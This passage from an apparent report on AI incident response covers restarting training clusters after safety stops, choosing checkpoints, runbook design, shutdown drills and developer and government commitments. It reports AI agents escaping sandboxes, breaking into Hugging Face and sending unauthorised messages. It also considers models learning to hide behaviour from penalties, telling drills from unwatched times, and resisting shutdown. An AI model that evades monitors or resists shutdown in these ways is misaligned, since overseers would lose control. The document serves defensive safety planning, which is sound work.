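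AWS now plans to test this recovery regularly, but operators will run into a different gap in some later restart. The runbook can give a default for such gaps: reduce the incoming work, restart a few machines, and continue only if the backlog is shrinking. The operators should choose how much to throttle, because the right amount depends on what has broken.

### Monitoring before models

Operators should be required to restore the network and log storage first, because monitoring needs both. Monitoring must then be working before any model can act.

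Engineers should switch monitoring on gradually because it can cause problems, as it did at OpenAI in 2024. It can also give false readings while other services are recovering. At AWS, the health-check software began using new machines before their network settings had arrived. Healthy machines alternately failed and passed the checks, and automatic systems kept removing them from service. Engineers kept the automatic response off from 9:36 a.m. to 2:09 p.m.

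If a safety monitor is unreliable, the restart of a training run should wait until someone has repaired it. Engineers will be tempted to switch off a monitor that keeps raising false alarms, but that would leave the model unwatched just when its new containment is least proven. Switching off an unreliable monitor was reasonable for a service that distributes web traffic, because the worst result was probably some failed connections.

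The signatories will already have seen the monitoring stop a test job, but the software has restarted since then, so engineers should repeat a short version of that test. They should also run the safety monitors on separate machines. When Google's cloud failed in June 2025, some customers could not see what was happening because their own monitoring ran on it.

### Choosing a checkpoint after a safety stop

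Investigators have to choose a checkpoint before the signatories can approve anything. The default after a safety stop is the last checkpoint saved before the earliest known misconduct, but investigators may need to go back further, because the model may have acquired the tendency days earlier and had no opportunity to show it.

Investigators can narrow down when the change happened by testing old checkpoints. With 150 checkpoints, they test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half should contain the change, and repeat. They need at most eight rounds to find where the tests start to fail. To be 95% confident that a checkpoint misbehaves in fewer than 1% of episodes, they need about 300 trials with no misbehavior, so the whole search could take 2,400 trials.

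The search works only if the behaviour persists once it appears and the tests can provoke it. If the tendency grew gradually, there is no sharp change to find, and somebody has to decide what level is unacceptable. Going back somewhat further than the test results indicate leaves a margin for both problems.

How much further to go depends on the cost of repeating the training, and the formula for how long to investigate applies here too. Somebody has to guess how much each extra day lowers the risk, and it should be someone outside the run's team.

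A later checkpoint may be the better choice if training had already begun to penalise the behaviour, because an older model might learn it again. But the penalties may have taught the newer model to hide the behaviour. OpenAI avoided this choice in September 2026 by never resuming training of the model involved, which is the safest option and the most expensive.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint achieves little if the tasks and rewards stay the same, because the model may learn the same behaviour again. The restart request should therefore state what will change. Whichever checkpoint the investigators choose, engineers must also archive and remove all unfinished episodes and any training examples that the later model produced. Some recovery systems are designed to resume unfinished episodes, and an older checkpoint that trained on them would learn from the behaviour that led to the stop.

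### The test job and the full run

A small test job can show that the layers work together, but it may miss faults that appear only at full size. In 2024, OpenAI tried its monitoring service on a test cluster and saw no problem, because the service overloaded only clusters above a certain size.

Before restarting the real model, engineers can test the power, cooling, network and storage at full load by running a dummy job that does meaningless arithmetic on every chip. This job contains no agent that could escape. The real model can then start on a few chips with a few sandboxes. Some training jobs run only at full size, but even those can start with most of their sandboxes switched off.

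#### An illustrative restart sequence

The sequence below is illustrative and has not been tested. It assumes an RL run with tools on 16,000 chips that draw 24 megawatts at full load. It also assumes that every machine is off, all signatures have been obtained, and the utility lets the load rise by at most 1 megawatt per minute. Times are in hours and minutes from the start.

| Time | Step | Continue when | Abort if |
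|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Power and cooling, one hall at a time | Temperatures are steady and backup power has passed a test | A breaker trips or a hall overheats: switch that hall off |
| 1:30 | Management network, logins and emergency account, with sandboxes cut off from outside | Staff can log in, and test connections from the sandboxes to the internet fail | A test connection gets out: switch off the sandbox network |
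| 2:15 | Scheduler, with job launching off | The old queue is archived and empty, and the hold is in force | Any job starts: shut the scheduler down |
| 2:30 | Storage | Repairs are complete and the checkpoint is identical to the approved one | The checkpoint differs: go back to the signatories |
| 4:00 | Monitoring and automatic stop | A staged violation raises an alert and stops a dummy job within a minute | Either one fails: start no model |
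| 4:30 | Dummy job on 64 chips, then on all of them | Power swings stay within the utility's limits for 30 minutes at full load | Swings exceed the limits: reduce the load at the agreed rate |
| 6:00 | Limited release of the hold: the real model on 64 chips | Two hours pass with every alert explained | The model tries to get out, or an alert is unexplained after 30 minutes: stop and renew the hold |
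| 8:00 | The real model with 10% of its sandboxes | Two more hours pass on the same terms | As in the previous step |
| 10:00 | Full release of the hold and start of the full run | Extra staff watch it for the first 24 hours | As in the previous step |

The ten hours before the full run would cost $400,000 in chip time at $2.50 per chip-hour. If the power had stayed on, engineers could do the first four steps as checks and save several hours.

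The times are for planning, and running late doesn't justify skipping a check. Anyone on duty may abort, but only the person leading the restart may move to the next step. Operators can wait longer, restart the halls in a different order or raise the load more slowly without asking anyone. They can also repair the storage before starting the scheduler, since both orders are safe while launching is off. They may not start a model before the isolation, monitoring and automatic stop have passed their tests.

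Routine fault stops do not need this sequence, and recovery software can go on handling them within minutes, provided that no safety hold applies.

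## Writing, rehearsing and checking the runbook

A restart sequence like that one is a draft until the people who will use it have tried it. It is also too terse for an engineer who opens it at three in the morning. "Staff can log in" is enough for a planning note, but it doesn't specify which staff, from where, or what to do if they can't.

### Steps that people can follow under pressure

In August 1987, Northwest Airlines Flight 255 took off from Detroit with its wing flaps retracted and crashed, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. The crew had not carried out the checklist that included the flaps, and the system that should have warned them had no power. The National Transportation Safety Board called for research into whether presenting checklists differently would help pilots use them properly. AIN's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations*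 (2023) recounts that NASA studied the question and found that checklists were misused for social reasons as well as because of poor design.

In *Cockpit Checklists*, Degani and Wiener reported a field study of how pilots used checklists and why they sometimes didn't. In their work for NASA, they recommended that pilots answer each item with the actual setting, such as "flaps 15", because a pilot used to answering "set" can say it without looking. For the same reason, an engineer working on a cluster should record "outgoing packets: 0" rather than "network isolated". They also recommended putting the most critical items near the top, since an interruption tends to cut off the end of a list.

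Their later work on procedures distinguishes four levels: philosophy, policy, procedure and practice. A cluster's philosophy might be that stopping a run needlessly does less harm than failing to stop one when necessary. A policy based on it might let anyone on duty stop a run. The procedure gives the steps, and practice is what engineers actually do. If managers profess that philosophy but mark engineers down for lost computing time, engineers will do what the performance reviews reward, however good the written procedure is. *Designing Flightdeck Procedures*, by Barshi, Mauro and Degani, later set out a process for designing, introducing and evaluating cockpit procedures.

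Nuclear regulators faced the same problem after Three Mile Island. *Human Engineering Guidelines for Use in Preparing Emergency Operating Procedures* (Fuchs, Engelschall and Imlay, 1981) reviewed typical deficiencies in plants' procedures and recommended ways to make them more usable. Under NUREG-0899, the NRC's own 1982 guidance, each plant should have a writers' guide so that all its procedures use the same format and vocabulary. A procedure should open with its entry conditions, the signs that a crew should use it. Each step should contain one action. The two-column layout that Roth and colleagues later studied adds to each step the expected result and what to do if it does not appear.

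NUREG-0899 also warns against putting instructions into cautions. In the feedwater emergency at plant 1, the only permission to start injection was in a caution that half the crews did not read aloud.

#### One instruction, rewritten

Suppose a runbook contains this line: "If an agent seems to have left its sandbox, isolate the affected systems and make sure all activity has stopped." An engineer following it has to work out what "seems" covers, which systems are affected, how to isolate them, and what would prove that activity has stopped.

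A better version starts with an entry condition. The procedure applies if responders have not shown within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, or sooner if anyone on duty believes an agent has reached a system outside its sandbox. Nobody has to know the cause or ask permission. The version then includes the reason for this rule. The agent can do more harm while people investigate, and a needless stop wastes a few hours. The steps below are illustrative.

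| Action | Expected result | If it does not appear | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Block the run's outside traffic at the sandbox gateway | The network switch counts no outgoing packets for one minute | Turn off the gateway's port on the switch | Mandatory, unless closing the connection would worsen harm already under way |
| 2. Place a safety hold on the run | The scheduler refuses a test launch | Switch off job launching for the whole cluster | Mandatory |
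| 3. Stop the run's inference servers | No server produces output after one minute | Disconnect the servers from the network | Mandatory |
| 4. Call the security lead | The lead answers within five minutes | Call the deputy | Mandatory |
| 5. Freeze the run's sandboxes | Their processor use falls to zero | Go to step 7 | Default |
| 6. Copy their memory and files to protected storage | The copy finishes within 15 minutes | Record what is missing and carry on | Default |
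| 7. End every process in the sandboxes | The host machines list none | Power off the hosts | Mandatory |
| 8. Read the gateway log, newest entries first | A list of the outside addresses contacted | Ask the network team for the switch's records | Advisory |

The hold comes before the step for the inference servers because recovery software might otherwise replace a killed worker within a second. Steps 5 and 6 are defaults because the security lead may have a good reason to give up some evidence, for example if frozen sandboxes keep resuming. Turning off the gateway's port would also cut off other runs, which is acceptable if the first command has failed.

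The runbook should give the reason for each step, even though the reason takes up space and an engineer in a hurry may skip it. Someone who knows why a step exists can more easily notice when it doesn't fit, and a reviewer will need the reason later to decide whether to keep the step.

Other people should review the runbook while it is being written. FacilitiesNet's *Develop Site-Specific Emergency Operating Procedures For Critical Facilities* describes a two-pass method for data centres. The author first writes the ten or so most important emergency procedures as plain narrative and sends them to the operations team, the engineer of record and the builders. Once they agree, the author adds the technical detail and sends the procedures back to the same people. This lets reviewers catch a mistaken idea of how the cooling works before the author writes detailed steps that depend on it.

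Saul (2026), who manages the AWS team that helps customers with security incidents, recommends drawing up a containment decision tree in advance. For each system, it should show what staff can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. On a training cluster, those consequences are easy to forget because the company's bill includes lost chip time but not harm to people outside the company.

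### Commands that enforce their own limits

Even a well-written procedure depends on the operator entering commands correctly. On February 28, 2017, an AWS engineer tried to remove a few servers from a system used for billing in S3, AWS's storage service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the engineer was authorised and was using an established playbook, but entered one input incorrectly. The command removed more servers than intended, including many that supported two other subsystems, one that tracked the location of every stored object and one that allocated space for new objects.

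Both subsystems needed a full restart, and S3 in that region could not serve requests in the meantime. The mistaken command was run at 9:37 a.m. Customers could read and delete files again from 12:26 p.m., and S3 was working normally by 1:54 p.m., 4 hours 17 minutes after the command. Other AWS services that stored data in S3 also failed, including the console for updating AWS's public status page, so for two hours AWS posted updates on Twitter and in a banner on the page.

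AWS responded by changing the tool, which now removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. A more binding playbook would not have prevented the incident, because the engineer was trying to follow it, and more discretion would not have helped either.

The two limits deal with different mistakes. The minimum works only if somebody has set it correctly, whereas the speed limit gives people time to notice a mistake of any kind. If a service can spare S servers, and staff need t minutes to notice a wrong command and cancel it, the tool should remove no more than

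S / t

servers a minute. With 100 to spare and ten minutes to react, that is ten a minute.

A safety stop needs almost the opposite settings. A tool that refuses to remove too much capacity, or removes it gradually, would keep a dangerous model running. The emergency command should be separate from the maintenance command and able to stop every job at once. Its limits should restrict which systems it can affect, so that a typing error cannot switch off the monitors, the logs or the hold.

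A tired engineer is quite likely to get the approved checkpoint's identifier wrong, because it is a long string of characters. The restart command should therefore refuse any checkpoint that the signatories have not approved. The engineer should also pick the run from a list that shows each run's name and size.

### When a runbook should become code

Once a command checks its own inputs, a person may not need to issue it. A step is a good candidate for automation if it comes up often, goes the same way each time, has a result that software can check, and is easy to undo. Recovery from a broken chip meets all four conditions, while releasing a safety hold meets none.

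A safety stop is rare, but its first actions are the same whatever went wrong, and a delay of even a few seconds matters. A single button or the automatic trip could carry out steps 1 to 3 in the table, with a person taking over from step 4.

Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes an accident with software that wiped the disks of machines Google was retiring. One job failed partway, and engineers ran it again. By then the list of machines still to wipe was correctly empty, but the software treated an empty list as "every machine". Within minutes it had started wiping all the machines in Google's content delivery network, which stores copies of popular data close to users. Few users noticed, because the main data centres took over, but reinstalling the machines took most of two days.

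A person asked to erase a worldwide network would probably have questioned the order. Automation removes that judgement, and nobody lists it as a step because people exercise it without being told. Whoever turns a runbook into code should look for cases that would make a sensible engineer pause, and add checks for them. Some cases will be missed, but a speed limit, which Google added afterwards, helps with those too.

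Automation also erodes operators' skills. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave operators the hard ones, with less practice than before. If software handles every restart for a year, an engineer who then has to restart the system by hand won't have done so for at least a year, and may never have.

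A runbook can combine instructions for people with commands for software. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes sample playbooks for AI incidents such as poisoned training data. Their step types come from CACAO, an open standard for writing security procedures that software can read. A CACAO step can be a command for a machine or an instruction for a person, and it can lead to different next steps depending on whether it succeeds or fails. For example, the software could block the traffic, then wait for a named engineer to decide what to do with the evidence. People and software would also use the same file, so an update could not leave either with outdated instructions.

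### How much runbooks help

*Site Reliability Engineering* also gives the best-known figure for the benefit. It reports that Google's engineers found repairs were roughly three times faster when the best response had been recorded in a playbook beforehand than when they were "winging it". The book gives no data or method, so the figure is best read as an estimate by experienced people, and it is ten years old.

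Better evidence comes from surgery. Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios. Teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with the checklists and 23% without them. The study measured missed steps, not speed or survival, and every crisis had a known best treatment. It is good evidence for writing down the response to a foreseeable emergency, but it has little bearing on unforeseen ones, where the crews studied by Roth and colleagues had to fill the gaps themselves.

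AI agents can now follow runbooks too, and three papers from 2025 measured how well:

- *Flow-of-Action* gave agents written procedures for finding the cause of software faults. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 35.5% for a standard agent without the procedures. The design of the agents also differed, so the procedures may not deserve all the credit.
- *SOP-Bench*, a test set of more than 1,800 tasks based on industrial procedures, found that two common kinds of agent completed 27% and 48% of them.
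- *Agentic Troubleshooting Guide Automation for Incident Management*, from Microsoft, reports success in about 94% of cases. Its system first converts each guide into an explicit map of which steps depend on which.

The models in these tests are now old, and current ones would presumably do better. The gap between the second and third results is probably due partly to the tasks and partly to how clearly the steps were written, since an agent has as much trouble with a vague step as a new employee does.

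Even at a 94% success rate, a cluster with eight faults a day would have about one failed recovery every two days. That is tolerable after a hardware fault if the software calls a person when it fails, but it would not be tolerable for a safety stop. No published trial seems to have tested agents or people on safety stops.

### Revising the rules and removing some

Runbooks go out of date, so somebody has to keep revising them. In their second paper of 2013, Hale and Borys propose a cycle for managing rules that starts with monitoring how people use the existing ones. In this cycle, the people who follow the rules discuss them regularly with their supervisors, who bring in technical, safety and legal experts where necessary.

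When someone has departed from a rule, the discussion has to establish why. If the rule was sound and the person was careless or hurried, managers enforce it or remove the cause of the hurry. If the rule was wrong, they rewrite or scrap it. If the situation was a rare exception, it is better left to a deviation clause. People test a new rule before managers approve it and teach it to everyone, and then the monitoring starts again. Hale and Borys offered this as a reasoned framework for others to test in the field, not as a proven method.

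Organisations neglect to scrap rules. After an incident it is natural to add a step, and nobody gets blamed for leaving one in. But a check that holds up a 16,000-chip cluster for five minutes costs about $3,300 at $2.50 per chip-hour. At eight restarts a day, that is $800,000 a month, and engineers will find a way round the check well before anyone calculates this cost.

A check that has caught nothing for a year may still be worth keeping, since some dangers are rare. The reviewer should ask whether the danger is still there. If engineers added a five-minute wait because of a storage bug, and have since fixed the bug, the wait can go. Without a recorded reason, the reviewer can't tell, and will sensibly leave the step alone. Each step should therefore have a recorded reason, along with an owner and a review date.

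Real safety stops will produce too few deviations to learn from quickly, so near misses matter more. In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices define a near miss as an event that was not an incident but came close to becoming one, or foreseeably could have become one. OpenAI's sighting of unauthorised messages in May 2026 would arguably have counted.

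### Drills

S3's restart in 2017 was slow partly because AWS had not completely restarted either of the affected subsystems in its larger regions for many years. The service had grown enormously since then, so restarting it and checking the data took longer than expected. A cluster's safety stop could go untested for just as long, because the fault stops that happen every day use different software and don't test it.

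The rehearsal that takes the least effort is a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an invented incident. In-Q-Tel (2026) offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system that fails in a high-stakes setting. Participants can discover that two managers each think the other has the authority to release a hold, but they would have to run the stop command to find out that it no longer works.

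A discussion exercise also moves only as fast as people talk. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants also noted that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to several connected services. A realistic drill should therefore have a time limit and a simulated agent that already holds a password for a second system.

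How often to test depends on how long a hidden fault could last. Suppose the stop mechanism breaks unnoticed once every M months on average, and staff test it every T months. If every test finds the fault and somebody repairs it at once, the mechanism is broken for about

T / (2M)

of the time, as long as T is much shorter than M. This is the rule for lost work between checkpoints in another guise. With M at 24 months, quarterly tests leave the mechanism broken about 6% of the time, monthly tests 2%, and daily tests less than 0.1%. Since most such faults probably arrive with a software change, a test after every change is worth more than the calendar suggests.

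Software can stop a dummy job every day, which is too often for a full drill. The intervals below are judgements for a cluster that trains models with tools.

| Rehearsal | How often | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Software stops a dummy job and tries to restart it under a hold | Daily, and after changes to the scheduler, gateway or recovery software | Seconds from the order to the last outgoing packet, processes still running, and whether the restart failed as it should |
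| The engineer on duty responds to a staged escape without warning | Monthly, sometimes at night | Time to acknowledge, decide and stop, and which steps the engineer skipped or changed |
| Staff locate every copy of a named model | Quarterly | How many they miss, including a few that the organisers have hidden |
| The signatories consider a restart request with a flaw in it | Twice a year | Whether anyone finds the flaw |
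| Engineers power off part of the cluster and bring it back | Yearly | The time for each layer, compared with the plan |

US grid operators have to test each blackstart generator at least once every three years. That interval would be far too long for a cluster, because its software changes much faster than a generator does.

FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*, a commentary on joint exercises, advises partners to agree beforehand on what counts as success. Otherwise one team may count an alert as a pass while another expects containment. In OpenAI's September incident, the alert worked but the automatic stop failed, so it would pass only under the first definition. A daily test of the whole chain, from a staged violation to the last packet, might have exposed the fault earlier.

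The slowest result matters more than the average, because an agent could exploit a single slow shutdown. Twelve successful monthly drills are weak evidence of reliability, since they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a stop that fails more than one time in five. About 300 clean runs of the daily software test bring the upper bound on the failure rate below one in 100, but only for failures that a dummy job can trigger.

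In some drills, the written steps should not work. The organisers can disable the first command, give the engineer a false reading, or stage a case where the deviation clause applies. Such drills let engineers practise the kind of judgement Dekker wanted organisations to teach, and show whether they believe they may use the clause. A few alerts should turn out to be harmless, or people will learn that the right response is always to stop.

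The staged agent can be a simple program that plays back recorded commands. A real model would be more realistic but riskier. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend using AI systems for such attacks only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI).

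They also advise that recovery after a training incident should neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect next time. For the same reason, it would be prudent to keep drill transcripts out of training data, since a model that has read hundreds of them might learn to tell drills from times when no one is watching.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can see very little of this. In August 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices for frontier AI, scored the containment plans of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI against six priority practices from its own standard. The practices include logging and monitoring what systems do inside the company, suspending work when flagged behaviour increases, and having independent parties check the controls. OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, and Anthropic and Meta scored lowest, according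 to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), an Italian report based on TechCrunch's coverage.

Guidelight used only public material, so a low score may mean a company has no plan or that it has not published one. OpenAI replied that it has a process for restricting permissions, pausing workloads or taking a model offline, and that it has used this process. Guidelight's chief scientist, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said he was struck by how little companies disclose about handling a serious incident.

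OpenAI earned its score largely because it had paused work after safety incidents and described what it required before restarting, even though it had no formal public plan for future ones. Oddly, this means the break-in at Hugging Face helped raise OpenAI's rating. Giving credit for an actual pause is defensible, since it is better evidence than a promise. But a developer that has had no incidents, or has not disclosed them, cannot earn credit in the same way, so the scores are not a ranking of how safe the companies are.

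Drills would let a company produce such evidence without an accident. Future of Life Institute's *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) reports that one developer held at least one full live emergency drill in the previous 12 months and has a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. An outsider learns from this that a drill took place, but not whether the stop worked.

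Without helping an attacker, a company could also publish the date of each drill, the systems it covered and left out, the longest time from alert to last outgoing packet, and the number of model copies that staff failed to find. An outside evaluator who chose the date, watched the drill and read the packet counts from the network switch could confirm those figures in a day.

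## Who can make a runbook binding

An evaluator who confirms those figures still cannot make a company follow its runbook. A mandatory step is binding only if someone other than the person who wants to skip it can insist on it. Ordinarily, the engineer's manager can do that. If the manager also wants to skip the step, enforcing it falls to senior executives, the board, an outside evaluator, a customer or insurer, or a government. Those less involved in running the cluster usually gain less from a quick restart, but they also find out later that a step was skipped.

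### Management and the board

Managers have the most power to make engineers follow a runbook, because they can discipline them, change their performance targets and pay for a technical lock. They have much less power to hold themselves to one, as OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), illustrates. Under the policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence and recommends what to do, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms.

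The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, criticised the framework's 2023 version for treating decisions to proceed and decisions to halt alike, with no veto over either. He wanted risky steps to require the agreement of all four groups involved, and he wanted each group to be able to halt everything in an emergency, which would apply the carrier rule to executives. OpenAI's 2025 version instead stated that the advisory group cannot "filibuster". The vetoes that OpenAI later proposed for safety cases are closer to what Mowshowitz wanted.

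Inside the company, only the board can enforce a rule against the chief executive. OpenAI's framework lets the board reverse a decision, but if the board first learns of a restart at its next meeting, the model will already have been running for weeks before the board can reverse it. A runbook could require management to tell a board committee that it plans to override a safety hold, then wait a fixed time for an objection before doing so.

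### OpenAI's promise to halt development

OpenAI's framework contains the best-known promise by a developer to stop its own work. It sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

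The company first applied this in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By August 18, some Astra training and evaluations were running under the new controls, but "a significant number" of workloads remained paused. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release.

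Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* described the slowdown as required by the framework. Fortune called it the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety. But the phrase "halt further development" might lead a reader to expect more than a partial pause. OpenAI could reply that its new controls were the missing standard, so work that met them could continue. The framework's wording allows this, because the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards. The 2023 text, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, instead made further development depend on results, allowing it only for models that scored "high" or below after safeguards.

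OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting it. OpenAI therefore worked out the standard for ending the halt while the halt was under way, then judged for itself whether it had met that standard. To its credit, it acted on a suspicion instead of waiting for proof, even though the delay was expensive, but nobody outside the company could have made it do more.

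The promise also has a narrow trigger, because it depends on a model's capabilities, not its past actions. It did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, since OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains this as a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research.

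In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but slower studies gave unclear results and took so long that stronger models were available before they finished.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety.
- Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone.

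Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors in building a highly capable model, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, cite a footnote that would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was advancing without similar ones. They also report the argument that the pledge gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger a costly pause. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will follow it in weakening their commitments. On balance, they still prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would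 not keep.

A company that can rewrite its own safety commitments risks only its reputation by doing so. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard every developer's safety commitments as worthless. That last view goes too far, because the policy did push Anthropic to build stronger safeguards against biological and chemical misuse.

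Anthropic's main argument applies to long pauses. Under the old pledge, a pause could have lasted for years if the required safeguards did not exist. A safety hold usually lasts for days or weeks, and two weeks is about 4% of a year. In the summer of 2026, after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks, so a company can evidently stop for that long and still compete. This doesn't show that it could stop often, since six two-week holds would take up 23% of the year.

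The incentive not to declare a threshold also applies to runbooks. If calling a shutdown a safety stop leads to weeks of investigation, a team will be tempted to call it a disk error instead. Someone outside the team therefore has to be able to classify it as a safety stop.

### Evaluators, customers and insurers

Outside evaluators would not lose a training run by insisting on a rule, but so far they have had little power to enforce one. Under Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework, they can criticise but cannot stop anything. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but not whether those procedures worked. OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing of a model when the company considers it warranted and a suitable tester is available.

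A developer could change that by contract, for example by giving an evaluator one of the two keys needed to release a safety hold. Few evaluators would want responsibility for a cluster that costs almost $1 million a day to leave idle. A less drastic arrangement would let management override the evaluator's refusal, but only if it published the refusal and its reasons for overriding it.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has provisions on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor appointed under it could still check whether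 a developer follows its own runbook, if the developer lets the auditor see the cluster.

Customers can ask for proof that a shutdown works before they sign a contract. But they care mostly about the finished product, and a model that escapes during training is likely to harm people who have never bought anything from its developer. An insurer that covers the developer's liability to others has a more direct interest, because it pays for that harm.

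After Three Mile Island, US nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and rates plants. The utilities' mutual insurer uses the ratings to help set premiums, so a poorly run plant pays more. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant had not improved enough. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism had far more effect after the shutdown. It told the owner's board that the company's management was at fault, and the top executives left.

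Insurance for AI developers is at a much earlier stage. In 2025 several large insurers asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies, and insurers have no reason to inspect risks they exclude.

#### Advice that others can make binding

Insurers and customers need a standard to refer to, and government advice can supply one. On August 20, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for organisations that build or operate AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it recommends:

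- a named person responsible for the agents' operation
- real-time monitoring of higher-risk activity, with people able to intervene
- the ability to halt autonomous activity immediately, including by cutting network access and communication with the model's infrastructure
- sandboxes for higher-risk agents, with network connections denied by default where possible

The NCSC's advice is not binding. Its advantage is that it came out quickly, about five weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and the NCSC plans to replace it with formal guidance. A customer could make one line of the advice an obligation by copying it into a contract. The contract would still need to set a time limit, because "immediately" could mean 35 seconds or an hour.

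### The AI Kill Switch Act

Regulators can impose a rule that a company does not want. The most direct proposal for shutdowns is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. It is still a bill before the House of Representatives.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security make rules for large developers through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. A developer would have to be able to stop a system's inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. CISA would also have to consider requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving its users to an earlier version.

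The department could order a company to act once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering its safety restrictions without authorisation.

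The company would then have to preserve the model's weights (its parameters) and telemetry (records of what it did), notify affected people where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would have to verify this independently, for example through an audit or inspection. The checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked in July 2026 shows why this rule is sound.

A company that failed to maintain the required capabilities would face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed an emergency order would face up to $20 million a day. The larger penalty is about 21 times the daily cost of idling the 16,000 chips in the earlier examples, so it would easily deter a developer from ignoring an order to stop such a run. But a model that brings in more than $7.3 billion a year earns over $20 million a day, so a company that cared only about money might rather pay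 the penalty than shut down such a model. The bill partly addresses this problem by letting the Attorney General sue for other relief, which could include a court order.

#### No way back

The bill sets no conditions for restarting a system. A company has 48 hours after an order to petition the department to reconsider it, but the order stays in force while the petition is pending. The petition fails if the department doesn't decide within five days. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

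These are ways to argue that the order was wrong. A company that accepts the order, spends a month repairing the fault and then wants to restart has no procedure to follow. The department could presumably lift the order, but the bill does not specify what evidence the department should require. Two days is also too short for most investigations, so a petition will often rest on guesses about the cause.

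At Peach Bottom, the NRC's order kept the plant closed until the owner had submitted a restart plan and the NRC had approved it. The first reactor restarted two years later. An AI law could likewise require the department to state what the company must show, and to answer a request for release from the order by a deadline. Treating silence as a refusal is a cautious default for a petition against the order, but for a restart request it could leave a repaired system idle because an official was too busy to reply.

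#### Models still in training

It is unclear whether the bill covers a model that nobody outside the company can use yet. To be covered, a company must offer "such technology" to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it. If each model counts separately, an unreleased one is exempt because it has no customers and no revenue. If one successful product is enough to cover the whole company, its unreleased models could fall under the bill once their development used more than $100 million of computing power. CISA would update the definitions each year and could settle the question.

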